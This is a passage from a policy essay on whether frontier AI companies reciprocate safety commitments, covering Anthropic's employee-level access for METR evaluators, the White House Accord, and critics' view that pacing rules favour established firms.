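OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon said that his company would match the commitment on evaluators, according to the news agency ANI. This looks more like reciprocity than any other case in 2026 because one company moved first and its rival promised to follow, although matching a promise is easier than matching an action.

The companies' conduct changed more slowly. On October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators published, according to people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies worried that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

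On October 15, about a month after Amodei's essay, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving this access to the nonprofit METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

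Anthropic had therefore begun to keep its promise. Four days later, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reported that OpenAI had not yet presented its own plan. Anthropic thus acted before OpenAI had done anything in return, though a short delay isn't a broken promise, especially when the parties are still negotiating terms.

Even Anthropic's action has several possible causes. The company cites both its September commitment and the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement it signed between the two announcements. It was also building on an existing practice. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an earlier exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

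Gyges argues that METR can't meaningfully check Anthropic because it has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. But Tom's Hardware reports that METR takes no money from AI companies.

For pacing, METR's credibility matters more than its lack of authority. OpenAI would have to believe what METR reported about Anthropic, so any doubt about METR's independence would make its reports less useful.

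A rival would need information about Anthropic's computing power and training to tell whether Anthropic was speeding up, but Anthropic considers some of that information too commercially sensitive to publish. METR could publish a conclusion without the figures, but the rival would have to take it on trust.

Reuters reports that another measure under discussion would bar evaluators from working inside two companies at once. This would reduce leaks, but evaluators could no longer compare the companies directly, and it would be harder to set up a shared inspector for all of them.

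### The letter, the Accord and the law

Fudenberg and Koh report that other leaders of AI companies, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI, also voiced support for pacing. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, urging the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would need. The letter is public pressure on a government rather than one developer's response to another. Its request for tools implies that the signatories thought the existing ones inadequate.

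On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, agreeing to four layers of safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the Accord has no penalties and does not change the pace of development, so it gives the companies no reason to slow down.

The Accord looks mainly like a response to political and public pressure. It may also involve some reciprocity, since the companies signed on the same day and each could sign knowing that its competitors were signing too. This removed the risk of going first, which is one obstacle to cooperation in a stag hunt, but it doesn't show that any company would have refused to sign alone.

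In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit a California law on advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI presents it as a response to legal requirements, not to a competitor. Because a law can apply to several companies at once, each has less reason to worry that its caution will put it at a disadvantage. However, a company's compliance with a safety law is little evidence of how it would respond if a rival sped up.

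### Does pacing protect established companies?

Fudenberg and Koh note critics' warnings that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. Large companies can afford audits, monitoring and safety staff more easily than newcomers. A rule that slowed every company equally would also help the leader keep its position.

Leading companies' public support for pacing is weak evidence that they put safety first. A company could also support it because it cared only about surviving to earn profits, or because it wanted to keep out newcomers.

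Still, a rule that benefits established companies may also reduce a real danger, and how much it shields them from competition depends partly on its design. If it limited only the most capable models, companies further behind could continue at full speed until they caught up, as laggards do under the pacing strategy. Established companies would keep some advantage, though, because a newcomer could not overtake the leader. Anthropic recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary paperwork when governments or other outside bodies decide who must prove that their systems are safe.

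Most of the race models leave out customers and therefore can't be used to weigh this advantage against the gain in safety. In several of them, fewer competitors mean less danger, so a rule that kept newcomers out could make the race safer while customers paid higher prices. How a leader treats the companies behind it would offer some evidence of its motives. A leader that wanted to reduce the danger could accept a careful rival catching up, while one that wanted to protect its position would favor rules that slowed that rival down.
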